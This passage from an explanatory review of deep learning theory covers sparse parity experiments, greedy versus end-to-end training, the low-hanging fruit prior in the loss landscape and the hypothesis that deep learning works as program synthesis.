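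Their experiments used a two-dimensional version with five levels and 50,000 training examples. A wide enough five-layer network reached almost zero error when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, but did far worse when most came from the finest levels. They found the same effect with two other fractals. With a fourth, the Sierpinski triangle, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough, possibly because the pattern has fewer pieces and is easier overall.

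Two layers of ReLU units are enough to represent sparse parity, so learning it with such units doesn't test the conjecture. To make sparse parity a test of depth, Barak and colleagues used deeper networks with polynomial activation functions. Trained end to end, such a network reached near-perfect accuracy. Greedy layer-wise training, which trains each layer to predict the label before adding the next, did no better than guessing. Barak and colleagues describe this result as a counterexample to the principle that "deep only works if shallow is good".

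Networks whose units square their inputs show how training layers together can succeed where greedy, layer-by-layer training fails. One layer of these units can multiply at most two bits together, and such products are uncorrelated with a parity of four bits. The first layer therefore can't lower the loss on its own, so greedy training makes no progress. Two layers can multiply four bits, and with random initial weights their output already contains a small amount of the right product. Gradient descent can increase that amount by changing both layers together.

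The counterexample refutes the principle as a rule about training, but not the formal conjecture. No single small task can refute the conjecture, because it concerns error rates exponentially close to 1/2. In fact, a single layer of squaring units can predict a four-bit parity fairly well. If s is the sum of the four relevant bits, 2 − s² has the correct sign for 14 of the 16 patterns. But its errors are so large that its average loss is no lower than that of a network that always outputs 0, so training does not favor it.

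The claim that gradual learning is necessary is easier to defend if a useful step can be as small as the slight linear advantage in the 2021 theorem by Malach, Kamath and colleagues. Parity on uniform inputs rules out the stronger claim that every stage must produce a worthwhile predictor or that each layer must be useful by itself.

### The low-hanging fruit prior

In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) try to explain deep learning as a whole with a less formal argument. They argue that gradient descent repeatedly makes whichever reduction in loss is easiest to reach, rather than finding the simplest solution overall. It should therefore favor combinations of separate heuristics over a single elegant algorithm that is useful only once it is complete.

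Suppose one solution requires 20 parameters to be right at once, while another has two parts of 10 parameters each, and each part lowers the loss by itself. If each parameter had an even chance of being right, finding all 20 together would take about a million guesses, while finding the two parts in turn would take about 2,000.

Vaintrob and Panickssery tested one consequence on images that each contain a handwritten digit and a background pattern. Both cues indicate the same label, so a network could solve the task with either. The network learned both at similar rates. By moving the trained weights in a suitable direction, they could disable the network's use of one cue while preserving its use of the other.

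Such moves raised the overall loss noticeably, although they had at first expected no change because the cues seemed redundant. They explain the rise with a simple calculation. Suppose that each cue is enough to classify 90% of the images, and that the network guesses among ten labels for the rest. The loss with one cue is then about 0.23. If the difficult images for the two cues are independent, only 1% of images are difficult for both, and the loss with both cues is about 0.023. A network that has learned one cue can therefore still lower its loss by learning the other. They describe each single-cue solution as a sloped canyon in the loss, leading down to the solution that uses both.

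Vaintrob and Panickssery's second experiment used modular addition, in which a network typically learns several redundant circuits, each based on a different frequency. The circuits formed one after another, but two or three often appeared together or almost together. They acknowledge that a purely greedy search would make such groups unlikely, and they have no full explanation.

The measurement that networks learned both cues supports the idea that they pick up separately useful cues. It can't show that they fail to learn solutions without useful parts, because both solutions to the task were easy. The argument about guessing parameters is an analogy, and it doesn't fully fit sparse parity, where gradient descent builds up the relevant weights while the loss stays flat instead of guessing the bits all at once. The amount of training needed still rises steeply with the number of bits that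 the network must find together, so the theory of leaps, which counts these bits, is a more accurate version of the same idea.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) proposes that deep learning works because it searches efficiently for simple programs built from reusable parts. Furman presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers share informally. The most direct evidence comes from studies of trained networks. After grokking, a network trained on modular addition represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020, a unit that responds to dog heads receives input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognize wheels, faces and buildings.

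Measurements of the image classifier are good evidence that complex features reuse simpler parts, but they don't show that the simpler parts formed first, because they were made on a finished network. Furman also acknowledges that such clear results are rare. Researchers may struggle to find programs in other networks because they lack the right tools, but that possibility isn't evidence that the programs are there.

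The part of the argument about gradual learning is more tentative. For common losses, moving a network's outputs in a straight line toward the correct function steadily lowers the loss. Learning then depends on which of these movements small changes in the weights can produce. If simple programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, networks would naturally learn in stages. Furman calls this "speculative and imprecise".

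Parity shows why gradient descent needs more than a path along which the loss falls. If the output is c times the correct label, raising c from 0 to 1 traces a straight path to the parity, and the hinge loss falls steadily along it. But small changes in the weights may make almost no progress along this path, as with the full parity in tree tensor networks.

A commenter on the post raised sparse parity as a difficult case and recalled a study in which the label was the parity of several simple image classifications. As the commenter remembered it, training on the final label alone stopped working at around four images, while training with labels for the individual images worked for up to 20. The commenter couldn't find the study, but the figures match the general pattern that parity is easier to learn with intermediate targets.

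Furman replied with another case, pseudorandom functions. Short programs can compute these functions, but no efficient method can distinguish them from random ones. A large enough network could contain such a program in its weights, but an efficient training method that learned these functions from examples would break the cryptography that relies on them. The existence of a short program is therefore not sufficient for learning, and the hypothesis needs a further condition on which programs gradient descent can reach.

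Another commenter objected that performance on new data depends only on the function a network computes, so the claim should be about simple functions instead of simple programs. The commenter also noted that a universal preference for simplicity should not depend on the subject matter, but the choice of architecture clearly affects how well networks generalize.

On the first point, Furman answered that gradient descent depends on how a network computes a function, because two networks with identical outputs can have different gradients. For example, a two-layer ReLU network whose weights and biases are all zero outputs 0 for every input and has zero gradient, so it never learns. The network in Daniely and Malach's parity proof also starts by outputting 0 for every input, but it finds the relevant bits in one gradient step.
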